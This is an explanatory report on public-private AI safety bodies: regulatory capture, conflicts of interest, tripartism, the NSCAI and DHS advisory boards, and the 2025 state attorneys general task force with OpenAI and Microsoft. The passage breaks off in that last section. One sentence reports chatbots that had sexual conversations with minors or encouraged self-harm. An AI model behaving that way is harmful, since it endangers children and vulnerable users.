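# Public-private bodies for AI safety: accountability, conflicts of interest and independent ethics organisations

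## How joint bodies are built and how conflicts of interest arise in them

Public-private bodies for AI safety are institutions in which a government and AI companies work together on AI risks, sometimes with civil-society groups. This report calls them "joint bodies", whether they are named task forces, boards, consortia or institutes. The United States, Britain and the European Union have each set one up since 2023. The arrangement is contentious because most of the companies involved are regulated firms, meaning companies whose products or conduct the body, or the government behind it, oversees or may later oversee. Scholars of regulation have argued for decades about whether an overseer can work closely with an industry and still act against it.

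### Why governments bring companies in

AI companies have models, staff and information that officials lack. A few firms build the frontier models, the most capable of their time, and employ many of the people who understand them. These firms are usually the first to learn when a model fails or someone misuses it. An official who wants to test a model before its release has to ask the owner. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of industry influence on American AI policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) accept that some company participation is both inevitable and desirable, because it lets regulators see what is going on and draw on technical skill.

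The same dependence is a weakness. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a proposal for private oversight of AI, lists regulators' reliance on industry information, along with campaign finance and shared professional networks, among the subtler ways an industry can win over its regulators.

Companies also might not share their expertise when a government merely asks for it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted the sources each comment cited. Comments from universities, civil-society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Businesses relied on websites, and cited research articles 83% less often than they cited websites. When they cited research by their own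 staff, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review.

Tran and colleagues take this as a sign that companies do not gain an information advantage over regulators through public comments alone. That seems right, though citation counts are weak evidence of what companies know but don't disclose. Companies seldom include internal test results and incident logs, the things a safety official most wants, in public comments. This is an argument for closer contact between companies and officials, and equally for giving somebody the power to demand these records.

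### Four forms

Joint bodies differ most in what they can do to a company.

An advisory committee gives government advice that ministers and agencies can ignore. Its members can still have considerable influence if they are involved early. One think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that the stage before a law is drafted may be the most important, because it determines how officials see the problem.

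A testing institute usually needs the developer's consent to examine a model, and its staff may learn things about the product that nobody else outside the company knows. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes government institutes that leave regulation to other agencies, which puts them in a better position to work with companies. The paper also gives the case against this division, which is that a voluntary relationship may reduce support for effective regulation and that keeping technical experts and legal powers in one agency could have benefits.

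A negotiated code is a set of commitments that officials and companies work out together, sometimes with civil-society groups. Without a statute that recognises it, the code is only a promise. If a statute does recognise it, a firm that follows the code has a ready way to show that it obeys the law, and a firm that refuses must show this by other means.

A self-regulatory organisation goes furthest. It is a private body, usually funded by an industry, that writes rules for its own members and enforces them, for instance with fines or expulsion. In the United States, for example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Regulatory Markets* describes a variant in which several private regulators compete to sell oversight to AI companies. The government would then oversee five or ten regulators instead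 of, say, a thousand firms. The paper concedes the danger that a regulator looking for customers will help them get around the government's goals.

### The choices that settle how a body works

Two bodies of the same form can behave very differently. Much depends on seven choices that the founders make, or fail to make.

| Choice | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Whether the body may examine its own members' failures or only general questions about AI |
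| Selection of members | Whether ministers, companies or an open process pick the people, and who can remove them |
| Funding | Whether the body could survive offending a company that pays for it |
| Access to information | Whether staff see unreleased models and incident reports, or only what companies choose to show |
| Right to publish | Whether findings reach the public without a company's consent, and how much the company can cut |
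| Power to compel | Whether anyone can force a firm to answer questions, change a product or pay a fine |
| Ending | Who can close the body, and what becomes of its files and unfinished work |

These choices interact, because evaluators need access to find a danger and the right to publish to warn others about it. The joint body need not hold the power to compel companies itself. That power can lie with a government backstop, a public authority that steps in when a voluntary or private arrangement fails. Companies then have a reason to cooperate with an institute or a code that has no enforcement power of its own.

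### Conflicts of interest and accountability

A conflict of interest is a private stake, such as a job, shares or funding, that could sway someone's judgement in a public role. A chief executive who advises a government on AI rules has a conflict from the day they are appointed, even if their advice turns out to be honest.

The two standard ways of handling a conflict of interest are recusal and waiver. Recusal means that the person steps aside from the decision. A waiver is official permission to take part anyway, typically on the ground that the government's need for the person's knowledge outweighs the risk posed by their stake. US federal law, for example, makes it a crime for officials to work on particular matters in which they have a financial interest, but allows agencies to grant waivers.

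Recusal works well when one member in ten has a stake in the question, but on a board of AI executives discussing AI regulation, it would remove the expertise the board was set up to provide. Joint bodies are therefore under constant pressure to waive recusal, or to stop counting these interests as conflicts by treating members as representatives of their companies. The second option has some merit, since nobody mistakes an open representative for a neutral party. A member who sits as an independent expert but holds shares is a harder case.

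The movement of staff between government and industry, known as the revolving door, also creates conflicts of interest, because an official who hopes to work for a company has a reason to please it. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a public-policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Another interviewee thought that government conflict-of-interest reviews were less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics offices often do not know what jobs in an AI company involve.

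Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms by which companies bend regulation and identified 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Ten were cases of the revolving door: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, officials held a stake in a company while in office.

Those figures are good evidence that the conflicts exist, but they do not reliably show how common the conflicts are. A quarter of the articles came from a collection the researchers had built around the subject, and the rest came from Reuters reports around three international AI summits. Two people read each article separately, and in 35 cases they identified no mechanism in common until they discussed it. Birhane and colleagues say that they do not try to measure how far capture occurs.

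Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. A board that publishes an annual report is not accountable in this sense if nobody can question or remove its members. Accountability is difficult in joint bodies because their members already answer to different people. The official answers to a minister or a legislature, the executive to shareholders, and the head of a charity to trustees and perhaps to donors. When the body makes a bad decision, each member can blame the others.

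### When influence becomes capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry uses its influence to turn its regulation to private benefit, against the public interest. In the classic statement, quoted in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that regulation is, in general, "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler had in mind established firms that welcome strict rules because the rules keep competitors out. Dickinson expects the same of large technology companies and concludes that legislatures should pass fewer laws aimed at particular technologies.

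*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses public choice theory, which studies regulators as people with their own incentives, and notes that conflicts of interest can arise without corruption. Officials who spend their working lives with one industry's engineers may come to see things as those engineers do.

Wei and colleagues give the most usable definition of capture for AI. It requires a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry influence on policymakers brought about. A rule that a company lobbied for is not capture if it is good for the public, and neither is a bad rule that officials devised on their own. This is a demanding test. A list of company executives on a government board is often treated as proof of capture, but it shows only an opportunity for it. Proof would require identifying a board decision that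 industry influence changed and explaining why the public was worse off.

That last step is difficult, because people disagree about what the public interest in AI is. Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts about this in 17 interviews in January and February 2024, and the experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews. There was less agreement on the other goals, which ranged from innovation and legal certainty to community empowerment.

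The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most at the time. Agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers treat as the problem, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, from formal lobbying to private dinners, came up in 13, the funding and promotion of sympathetic academics in ten, and companies' selective release of information in nine. Deference to technical or social standing came up in seven, as did companies' influence on the news media.

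Most interviewees feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Stigler's worry, that big firms would use regulation against competitors, came up in only three interviews. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

The finding about agenda-setting is the most important one for joint bodies, because setting an agenda is a large part of what they do. A think-tank executive worried that companies' own safety policies, and the voluntary commitments the White House announced in 2023, were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, where they can always produce more figures than the government can. This applies directly to testing institutes and the drafting of codes, where most of the work is technical.

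The researchers interviewed only seventeen people, chosen partly by convenience. The interviews show which channels informed observers had noticed, but not how much any of them influenced policy. No interviewee thought that companies were seeking capture through the structure of governing institutions at the time, but this was early 2024, when most of the joint bodies for AI were new or did not exist. Wei and colleagues list advisory boards among the safeguards against capture, but remark in a footnote that too many industry members on an advisory council could cause it. An advisory board can therefore guard against capture or contribute to it, depending on who selects the members.

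### Tripartism: adding a watchdog

Closeness between regulator and firm can be both useful and dangerous, and one answer is to include a third party in their dealings. Ian Ayres, an American legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, developed this idea in *Tripartism* (1991) and, at greater length, in the book *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

They start from a small game that the political scientist John Scholz devised. A factory can honour the purpose of a pollution law or evade it, and the regulator can enforce the law flexibly or to the letter. For each of the four combinations, the game specifies how much sulphur is removed from the air and the cost to the firm.

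| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Whatever the other side does, the firm saves money by evading and the regulator removes more sulphur by being strict. So they end up in the bottom right corner, with 75 tons and a bill of $3 million, although both would prefer the top left. If they expect to deal with each other for years, they can avoid this outcome by each cooperating as long as the other does and retaliating when the other stops.

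But the long relationship and the free hand that make this possible also let the regulator go soft. Ayres and Braithwaite represent that with a weight, α, which runs from 0 to 1. A captured regulator stops maximising the public payoff and instead maximises

α × (the firm's payoff) + (1 − α) × (the public payoff).

With Scholz's figures, and if 25 tons of sulphur are worth $1 million, the regulator no longer gains by punishing a firm that evades once α passes one third. The firm can then settle in the bottom left corner, where 50 tons are removed and it pays only $1 million.

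At the same value of α, the regulator also loses any wish to suddenly impose strict demands on a firm that has been cooperating in good faith. Some sympathy for the firm can therefore move the two from mutual hostility to cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture" and welcome it. Under the definition of Wei and colleagues, it would not be capture, because the public gains. The two pairs of terms differ, but both allow for a regulator who is friendly with an industry and still does the job. The aim is to keep the useful sympathy while preventing the harmful kind.

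Tripartism is their proposal for doing so. It gives a public-interest group three things:

- all the information that the regulator has;
- a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm make their deals;
- the same legal standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute over breaches.

Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest case is safety at work. An elected union representative accompanies the inspector round the factory, attends the closing meeting, and receives the report and later letters. If the inspector lets a dangerous machine keep running, the representative can take enforcement action instead. Ayres and Braithwaite note that most Australian states had recently reformed their laws along these lines. In AI, the third party might be an independent ethics organisation, a non-profit advocacy or research group that speaks for the public interest and that no AI company controls. It might also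 be an independent evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or reviews a company's safety claims.

An invented example, with numbers that are not Ayres and Braithwaite's, shows what the third party does to a firm's calculation. Suppose that lax enforcement is worth 10 to a firm, and that the favours which win over the regulator cost it 2. If someone exposes the arrangement, the firm loses the 10 and pays a fine of 20. Call the chance of exposure p. The deal pays only if

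10(1 − p) − 20p > 2,

which works out at p < 0.27. With nobody watching except a regulator who has accepted the favours, p may well be that low. Now let in a group that reads the regulator's files and sits in on the meetings, and suppose that p rises to 0.5. The firm can expect to lose 5 on the deal, and 7 once it has paid for the favours. It will not bother.

The deal can become profitable again if the firm also wins over the group. Suppose the group's silence reduces the chance of exposure to zero. The firm is then sure of its 10, less the 2 for the regulator, so the deal is profitable as long as the group's silence costs less than 8. A grant or the prospect of an invitation to the next body might secure that silence without a bribe, which is why it matters who pays the watchdog and whether donations affect what non-profits are willing to say.

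Ayres and Braithwaite anticipated this problem and proposed giving several groups the power to act. The firm must then win over every group, because a single holdout can go to court. In the example, buying the silence of two groups at 3 each leaves the firm with a profit of 2, while buying the silence of three leaves it with a loss of 1. Some activists cannot be bought, and the more groups there are, the more likely it is that such a person leads one of them. Members of a group that has sold out can also replace its leaders or found a rival. They can do this only if they find out about the deal, so a group that attends confidential talks and may not tell anyone about them offers much weaker protection.

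The opposite worry is a group that fights everything. If a watchdog sues cooperative firms as readily as cheats, firms lose their reason to cooperate, yet some leaders win more support by losing dramatic fights than by settling quietly. A little evidence for this worry comes from Scholz, who compared workplace-safety enforcement across 34 US states and found it less effective where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that the study measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and that poor enforcement might itself cause complaints. They also argue that excluding groups makes them more zealous, because in their game-theory model a group that cannot see whether a firm is cooperating does best by always attacking. This may be true, but it is a result of the model, and they offer little data for it.

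Tripartism has two practical conditions that look harder to meet in AI than in a factory. First, Ayres and Braithwaite say that it fails where the weaker party has neither a power base nor a source of information, so public money may have to pay for that party's experts and lawyers. Second, someone has to choose the group. Workers can elect a safety representative, but the people a frontier model might harm have no such election. The notes to *Tripartism* mention two methods that would keep the decision away from the regulator and the firm. Political parties could name their preferred groups in election platforms, or every citizen could receive a voucher to give to a group of their choice.

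*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) proposes a related but more modest idea for the European Union. Researchers and civil-society groups would audit AI systems themselves, to guard against false assurances from official audits, and would have access to the data they need. Other writers doubt that empowering such groups would help much. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the 1992 book, objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate how subtly interest groups exert influence, so their reforms would probably not make regulation serve the general welfare any better. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves called the case in *Tripartism* "purely theoretical" and asked others to find out where it held.

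## Company executives on two US federal advisory boards

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a watchdog to have all the information the regulator has. A US law gives the public a weaker right to information about federal advisory committees. Technology executives held a large share of the seats on two such committees on AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) worked from 2018 to 2021, mostly on defence, and met in private until a court forced it to open its meetings in 2020. The Department of Homeland Security's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board sat from April 2024 to January 2025, and the department exempted it from that law from the start.

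### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972. It thought that advisory committees were a useful source of expertise but wanted the public to know what they were doing, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The act covers almost any group that a statute, the president or an agency sets up to advise the executive branch, whatever its name. The act and its regulations impose four main duties:

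- the membership must be fairly balanced in the points of view it represents;
- the committee must announce its meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and let the public attend;
- it must make its papers available without waiting for a request, for as long as it exists;
- the agency must check members' interests against the federal ethics rules.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) works differently. Under FOIA, an agency hands over records it already has when somebody asks for them.

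Under the 1972 act, an agency can close a session that deals with secrets and withhold papers that are exempt from disclosure under FOIA. The act does not cover committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. Congress can also exempt a body by name, as it did for a commission on cybersecurity in the same statute that created the NSCAI. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt that department's committees.

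Enforcement is weak. The act gives private citizens no right to sue, so a challenger has to ask a judge for a writ of mandamus, which orders an official to carry out a clear legal duty. A secret meeting is easy to prove, but lopsided membership is much harder because the act sets no quota for any interest. Judges have also disagreed about whether they can rule on balance.

### The National Security Commission on AI

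Congress created the NSCAI in August 2018 and gave it $10 million from the Defense Department's budget. The commission had to work out how the United States could advance AI to meet its security and defence needs. Ethics was one of the nine subjects it was assigned.

The leading members of both parties on six congressional committees picked twelve of the fifteen commissioners. The Secretary of Defense picked two and the Secretary of Commerce one, according to Judge McFadden's earlier ruling in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). No company chose a member, but with fourteen politicians and officials filling the fifteen seats, nobody was responsible for the commission's overall balance.

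Eric Schmidt chaired the commission. He had led Google and then its parent company, Alphabet, until 2017, and he remained a technical adviser to Alphabet until 2020, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*. He was therefore advising one of the largest AI companies for part of his time as chair. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice-chair.

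The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit research and advocacy group, listed the commissioners' employers as of December 2019. Four commissioners worked for large technology companies. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services, Andrew Moore headed Google's cloud AI business and Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research labs. In a later criticism, EPIC pointed out that Google, Oracle and Amazon regularly compete for defence contracts. Mignon Clyburn, a former telecommunications regulator with a fellowship from the Open Society Foundations, came closest to being a public-interest member. No commissioner led a privacy or civil-rights group.

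The conflict of interest here concerned federal spending more than regulation. In its final report of March 2021, the commission urged the government to double its funding of AI research and development, to $32 billion a year by 2026, and to partner with American companies. Eleven days later, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) presented these recommendations to two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony*.

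### Schmidt's investments and the ethics rules

Schmidt's holdings attracted more attention than the other commissioners' jobs. In December 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) wrote to the Secretary of Defense about them, relying largely on reporting by the news site Protocol. Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in companies focused on AI. His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed Duality Technologies, which won contracts with the Pentagon's research agency while Schmidt still chaired the NSCAI. The firm had also backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for contracts with a $950 million ceiling on possible orders.

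In April 2024 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* that a foundation controlled by Schmidt and his wife put nearly $17 million in 2019 into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a private equity firm with many Chinese AI companies in its portfolio. This is weak evidence of a financial motive, because Schmidt had a fortune of $23.5 billion in 2021, the money belonged to a non-profit foundation, and he was warning Washington about an industry in which the foundation had a stake. The American defence start-ups are a more serious concern, because their sales could rise if the government followed the commission's advice.

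The group also obtained emails about a trip Schmidt made to China in November 2019. An employee of Schmidt Futures, his private philanthropic venture, had asked the commission's staff to suggest people Schmidt could meet there "in a personal capacity". A research director at the commission agreed the same day to help. Federal ethics rules forbid officials to use their subordinates' working time for private purposes, so this could have been a breach, although the emails do not show what the staff recommended.

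Schmidt served as a special government employee, a category for people who work for the government temporarily and usually keep their outside jobs. Warren explained that the Defense Department requires such advisers to disclose their financial interests and sign a statement disqualifying themselves from particular matters that could affect those interests. An adviser who takes part anyway can face up to five years in prison or a civil penalty, which in 2022 could reach $110,107 for each violation.

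Under these rules, a commission can legally be full of people who stand to gain from its advice. The rules apply only to a "particular matter", such as a contract, a grant or a rule for one industry. Broad policy that affects many different groups does not count, so members may well be allowed to advise doubling federal spending on AI research. A further regulation lets members of advisory committees take part in matters that affect their employer's whole industry, as long as the employer gains no more than its competitors. That exception does not cover shares the members own.

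Warren asked whether the department had given Schmidt or any other member a waiver, or had told anyone to sell investments or step aside. She also wanted agencies to publish the ethics and recusal records of committee members. Neither Warren nor the Tech Transparency Project showed that Schmidt's investments changed a recommendation. Researchers have compared the votes of drug advisory committee members with and without such stakes, but they can't make that kind of comparison with a single commission. The case shows an opportunity for capture, as Wei and colleagues define it.

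### EPIC's lawsuit

In February 2019 EPIC asked the Defense Department for the commission's records and first report, and for notice of its meetings and access to them. The department declined to speed up the request. In September EPIC sent a similar request to the commission itself, which acknowledged it but did nothing more. Sixteen days later EPIC sued. Its *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) relied on both FOIA and the Federal Advisory Committee Act. By then the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings, all closed to the public.

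EPIC first asked for a court order requiring rapid release of the records. Judge Trevor McFadden refused in October because the group had not shown that waiting would cause irreparable harm. The hearing also revealed that the commission had no system for answering FOIA requests, because the government believed that the commission was not subject to FOIA.

FOIA applies only to an "agency". The government argued that the commission was not one because it only gave advice. McFadden relied on the wording of the statutes. FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had created the commission in those terms. Congress had also exempted the cybersecurity commission from FOIA in the same act, which showed that it could have exempted the NSCAI too. On 3 December 2019 McFadden ruled that FOIA covered the NSCAI, and in late January 2020 the commission released its first 105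 pages.

Having lost on whether the commission was an agency, the government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, so the commission did not have to open its meetings. The U.S. District Court rejected this argument on 1 June 2020. It reasoned that a body with the power to make binding decisions might be too powerful to count as an adviser, but the NSCAI had no such power. The NSCAI was therefore both an agency under FOIA and an advisory committee, so it had to release existing records on request and open its future meetings to the public.

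The government's second argument matters more for boards of executives. The 1972 act does not cover committees of permanent federal employees, and on paper the commissioners were federal employees. The court replied that their posts were temporary, they all had other jobs, and the full commission met only every other month. It cited a 1993 appeals court warning that an agency could otherwise avoid the act by hiring ten private citizens for two days.

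EPIC got its writ of mandamus only after the commission had held five closed plenary meetings and published a first set of recommendations. The order came more than 21 months after Congress created the commission and nine months before the final report. Levine (2020), in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, thought the order could still have a noticeable effect because Congress had extended the commission's life by a year. The commission did hold public meetings before it approved the report. The two sides settled the rest of the case in July 2021 (Bloomberg Law, *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved*, 2021).

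### What the documents showed

The commission released records to EPIC fourteen times in thirteen months. The files included working-group papers and emails from Catz, Horvitz, Jassy, Moore and Schmidt. They also showed that Schmidt's ethics disclosure form was 38 pages long, when such forms are usually no more than a dozen pages (EPIC, 2021). The length suggests that ethics officials had many interests to check, but it doesn't show how well they checked them.

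In a 2019 email that EPIC (2021) published, Schmidt and Work offered to preview the commission's findings for the Senate's two party leaders and to hear feedback before the interim report came out. "You are our most important customer," they wrote. The commission had good reason to keep Congress informed, since Congress had created it, but the public had no comparable chance to comment on the findings at that stage.

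EPIC (2021) also published comments that Schmidt, the chairman, sent in August 2019 on an internal paper about the commission's beliefs. He wrote that some of the most innovative uses of AI would appear first in China, because of its lack of regulation and its large and forgiving market for start-ups. This is a small example of the agenda-setting that worried most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed. It may also have been Schmidt's honest opinion, and a chairman is supposed to comment on drafts. The records include an exchange about a footnote in the interim report that sharply criticised the European Union's data-protection law, but the commission blacked out the names of the people who wrote it.

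EPIC's descriptions of these releases do not identify any recommendation that a company member changed to benefit their company. The final report was also less one-sided than the commission's membership might suggest. It recommended risk assessments for federal AI systems, an independent auditor and a task force to propose legal restrictions on the use of AI. It did not recommend the binding limits that EPIC had asked for, or a ban on autonomous weapons. The lawsuit won EPIC the right to watch meetings and read records, which is much less than the participation Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind.

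### The Homeland Security board

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required the Department of Homeland Security to set up an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, transport and manufacturing. Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, announced 22 members in April 2024 and chaired the board. Fortune (2024) reported that it would meet in May and then every quarter. The original members are listed below by sector.

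| Sector | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 10 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Alphabet), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Adam Selipsky (Amazon Web Services), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Shantanu Narayen (Adobe), Chuck Robbins (Cisco) |
| Other companies | 3 | Ed Bastian (Delta Air Lines), Vicki Hollub (Occidental Petroleum), Kathy Warden (Northrop Grumman) |
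| Civil-rights and other non-profit groups | 4 | Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights), Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence) |
| Universities and think tanks | 2 | Fei-Fei Li (Stanford University), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution) |
| Government | 3 | Wes Moore (Governor of Maryland), Bruce Harrell (Mayor of Seattle), Arati Prabhakar (White House science office) |

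Company chiefs therefore held 13 of the 22 seats. One complaint about the choice of companies, reported in ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*, was that no member represented developers who publish their models for anyone to use and alter. Meta, then the best-known American company doing so, had no seat. Advice from a board like this could unintentionally favour closed models, because no member would be harmed by a rule that suited those models better.

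The department presented the spread of members as a strength. Its announcement, which SecurityInfoWatch carried, described them as representatives of software and hardware companies, infrastructure operators, public officials, the civil-rights community and academia. A practical argument for including suppliers is that an electricity company buys its AI from a small number of them, and they are more likely to be able to follow advice they helped to write. But suppliers also have products to sell. When the board began, Krishna, whose company IBM sells AI and security software, praised AI's ability to protect infrastructure from cyberattacks, in a statement that appears in Help Net Security's *DHS establishes AI Safety and Security Board to protect critical infrastructure*.

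The civil-rights members made this board broader than the NSCAI. Hewitt and Wiley led large national organisations whose supporters gave them a base outside the board. They could raise discrimination or surveillance before officials settled on a text. They could not outvote the companies, and the board's advisory role gave them no power to take enforcement action if the department ignored them.

In the notice that made the board official, the Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), Mayorkas exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 open-meetings law, "in recognition of the sensitive nature of the subject matter involved". The exemption was lawful under the Homeland Security Act, but it also removed the legal duty to balance the membership, so critics of the board's make-up could not sue under the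 1972 act.

### The framework of November 2024

On 14 November 2024 the department published the board's main product, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. It covers three dangers: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install them. It divides the work of preventing these among cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government.

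Cloud providers, for example, should vet their hardware suppliers, control access to data centres and watch for suspicious activity. Developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessment of those that pose heightened risks. Power companies and hospitals that use the models should keep people involved in important decisions, disclose to the public how they use AI, and tell developers how the models perform. Civil society's roles include doing research and helping to set standards.

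The framework was voluntary, with no fines or inspections. Its main merit was that it set out who was responsible for what. After an AI failure at a water plant, the software company and the plant's operator can each claim that safety was the other's job, and an agreed list of duties makes that harder. A regulator or court could in principle later use such a list to judge whether reasonable care had been taken. However, the chief executives of several companies that would carry out the developers' duties sat on the board that helped to write them, and the public had no right to see which duties they had argued against.

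The board lasted less than ten weeks after the framework came out. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order. The same day, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, including this board's.

### Openness, influence and durability

The NSCAI is a good test of the department's reason for secrecy, because its subject was at least as sensitive and its members received classified briefings. It still held public meetings in its last year, because the 1972 act allows a committee to close the sensitive parts and open the rest. Homeland Security could have done the same. Chief executives may speak more freely about weaknesses in their products when competitors and reporters are absent. That is a reason to close particular sessions, but the exemption covered the whole board. FOIA still applied to the department's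 own records, though anyone who wanted them had to know what to ask for and then wait.

The two boards also treated their members' interests differently. The NSCAI's commissioners were federal employees who were supposed to serve the public, whatever their other jobs. The Department of Homeland Security described its board's members as representatives of their sectors. The second arrangement is more open about members' loyalties, but that does little to help outsiders judge the advice if the advice stays private.

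The NSCAI had far more influence on law than the Homeland Security board. The committee leaders who picked most of its members could turn its advice into legislation, and the commission supplied draft legislative text with its final report. According to Warren, the Senate's version of the defence authorisation act for 2023 included an extra $75 million to carry out the commission's recommendations. The Homeland Security board reported to one cabinet secretary and produced guidance, so its members had less influence over public spending. This suggests that a board's openness should depend on its influence, but in these cases it depended on whether the statute that allowed the board also allowed an exemption. EPIC had to sue even where there was no exemption.

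The NSCAI's basis in statute also made it harder to close. Congress extended its fixed end date once, and the commission finished its work before it disbanded in October 2021. The other board depended on particular officials, and their successors ended it in a day.

Schmidt then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that his family's foundation funds, and brought in Work, along with the NSCAI's executive director and at least a dozen of its staff. The purpose was to continue the commission's work outside government, according to The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022). A spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that lawyers would closely monitor potential conflicts of interest. But as a private organisation, the project does not have to hold open meetings or answer FOIA requests, so it was not bound by the rules that EPIC had spent almost two years enforcing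 against the commission. In June 2025 the project hosted an AI exposition in Washington that drew state and federal officials, and Schmidt was still the project's chairman and main funder, according to Fortune (2025).

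## State attorneys general, OpenAI and Microsoft: the AI Task Force of 2025

In November 2025, two state attorneys general, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah, announced an AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft. A private non-profit group, the Attorney General Alliance, helps to run it. The task force is not subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which covers only bodies that advise the federal government.

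An attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state, and voters elect most of them. They enforce consumer-protection law, which lets them demand a company's documents, sue it and ask a judge to change how it does business. Unlike the two federal boards, which could only advise, attorneys general could use these powers to back whatever the task force agrees. They could also use them to sue their own partners on the task force.

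### Three tasks

In the launch announcement of 13 November, the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025), Jackson, a Democrat, and Brown, a Republican, gave the task force three jobs:

- work with law enforcement, experts and other interested parties to spot new AI problems, so that attorneys general can protect the public;
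- develop basic safeguards that AI developers should follow to reduce harm, especially to children;
- create a standing forum that tracks developments in AI and coordinates responses.

The emphasis on children followed a year of reports about chatbots that had sexual conversations with minors or encouraged self-harm. OpenAI and Microsoft already disagreed about whether to allow erotic content for adults. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that its products would allow erotic conversations with verified adults. Duffy's *OpenAI and Microsoft team up with state law enforcers* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, then told CNN that his company would not allow them even for adults. If a safeguard needs both companies' agreement, they may well settle on the looser policy.

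Duffy also reported that the safeguards would "technically be voluntary". They could still matter in court. Consumer-protection laws forbid deceptive claims, so an attorney general would have grounds to sue a company that advertises its compliance with a safeguard and then breaks it. But a company that kept to a weak safeguard could tell a jury that it had done what attorneys general asked. This would not be a complete defence, but it gives companies a reason to want modest safeguards endorsed by attorneys general.

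The task force first met online on 14 January 2026. Jackson addressed dozens of attorneys general, and his office streamed the meeting live, according to Kingdollar (2026), in *As Jeff Jackson battles Trump*. The NSCAI, by contrast, opened its meetings only under a court order. At the task force's meeting, a lawyer from the Alliance led a discussion, and the states raised child safety, deepfake pornography, privacy and security. The co-chairs then took questions from reporters. Both said their priorities included deepfake pornography, chatbots' effects on children and large companies' responsibility for harmful content. Brown said that attorneys general can often act faster than legislatures and might need to go to court, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026).

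### The organisers' case

Jackson mainly argued that Congress had done too little. He told Duffy that it had "left a vacuum" that attorneys general should try to fill. Congress had passed one AI law that year, against non-consensual deepfake pornography. Republicans in Congress had also tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, and Jackson and Brown were among 40 attorneys general who successfully pushed for its removal from a budget bill.

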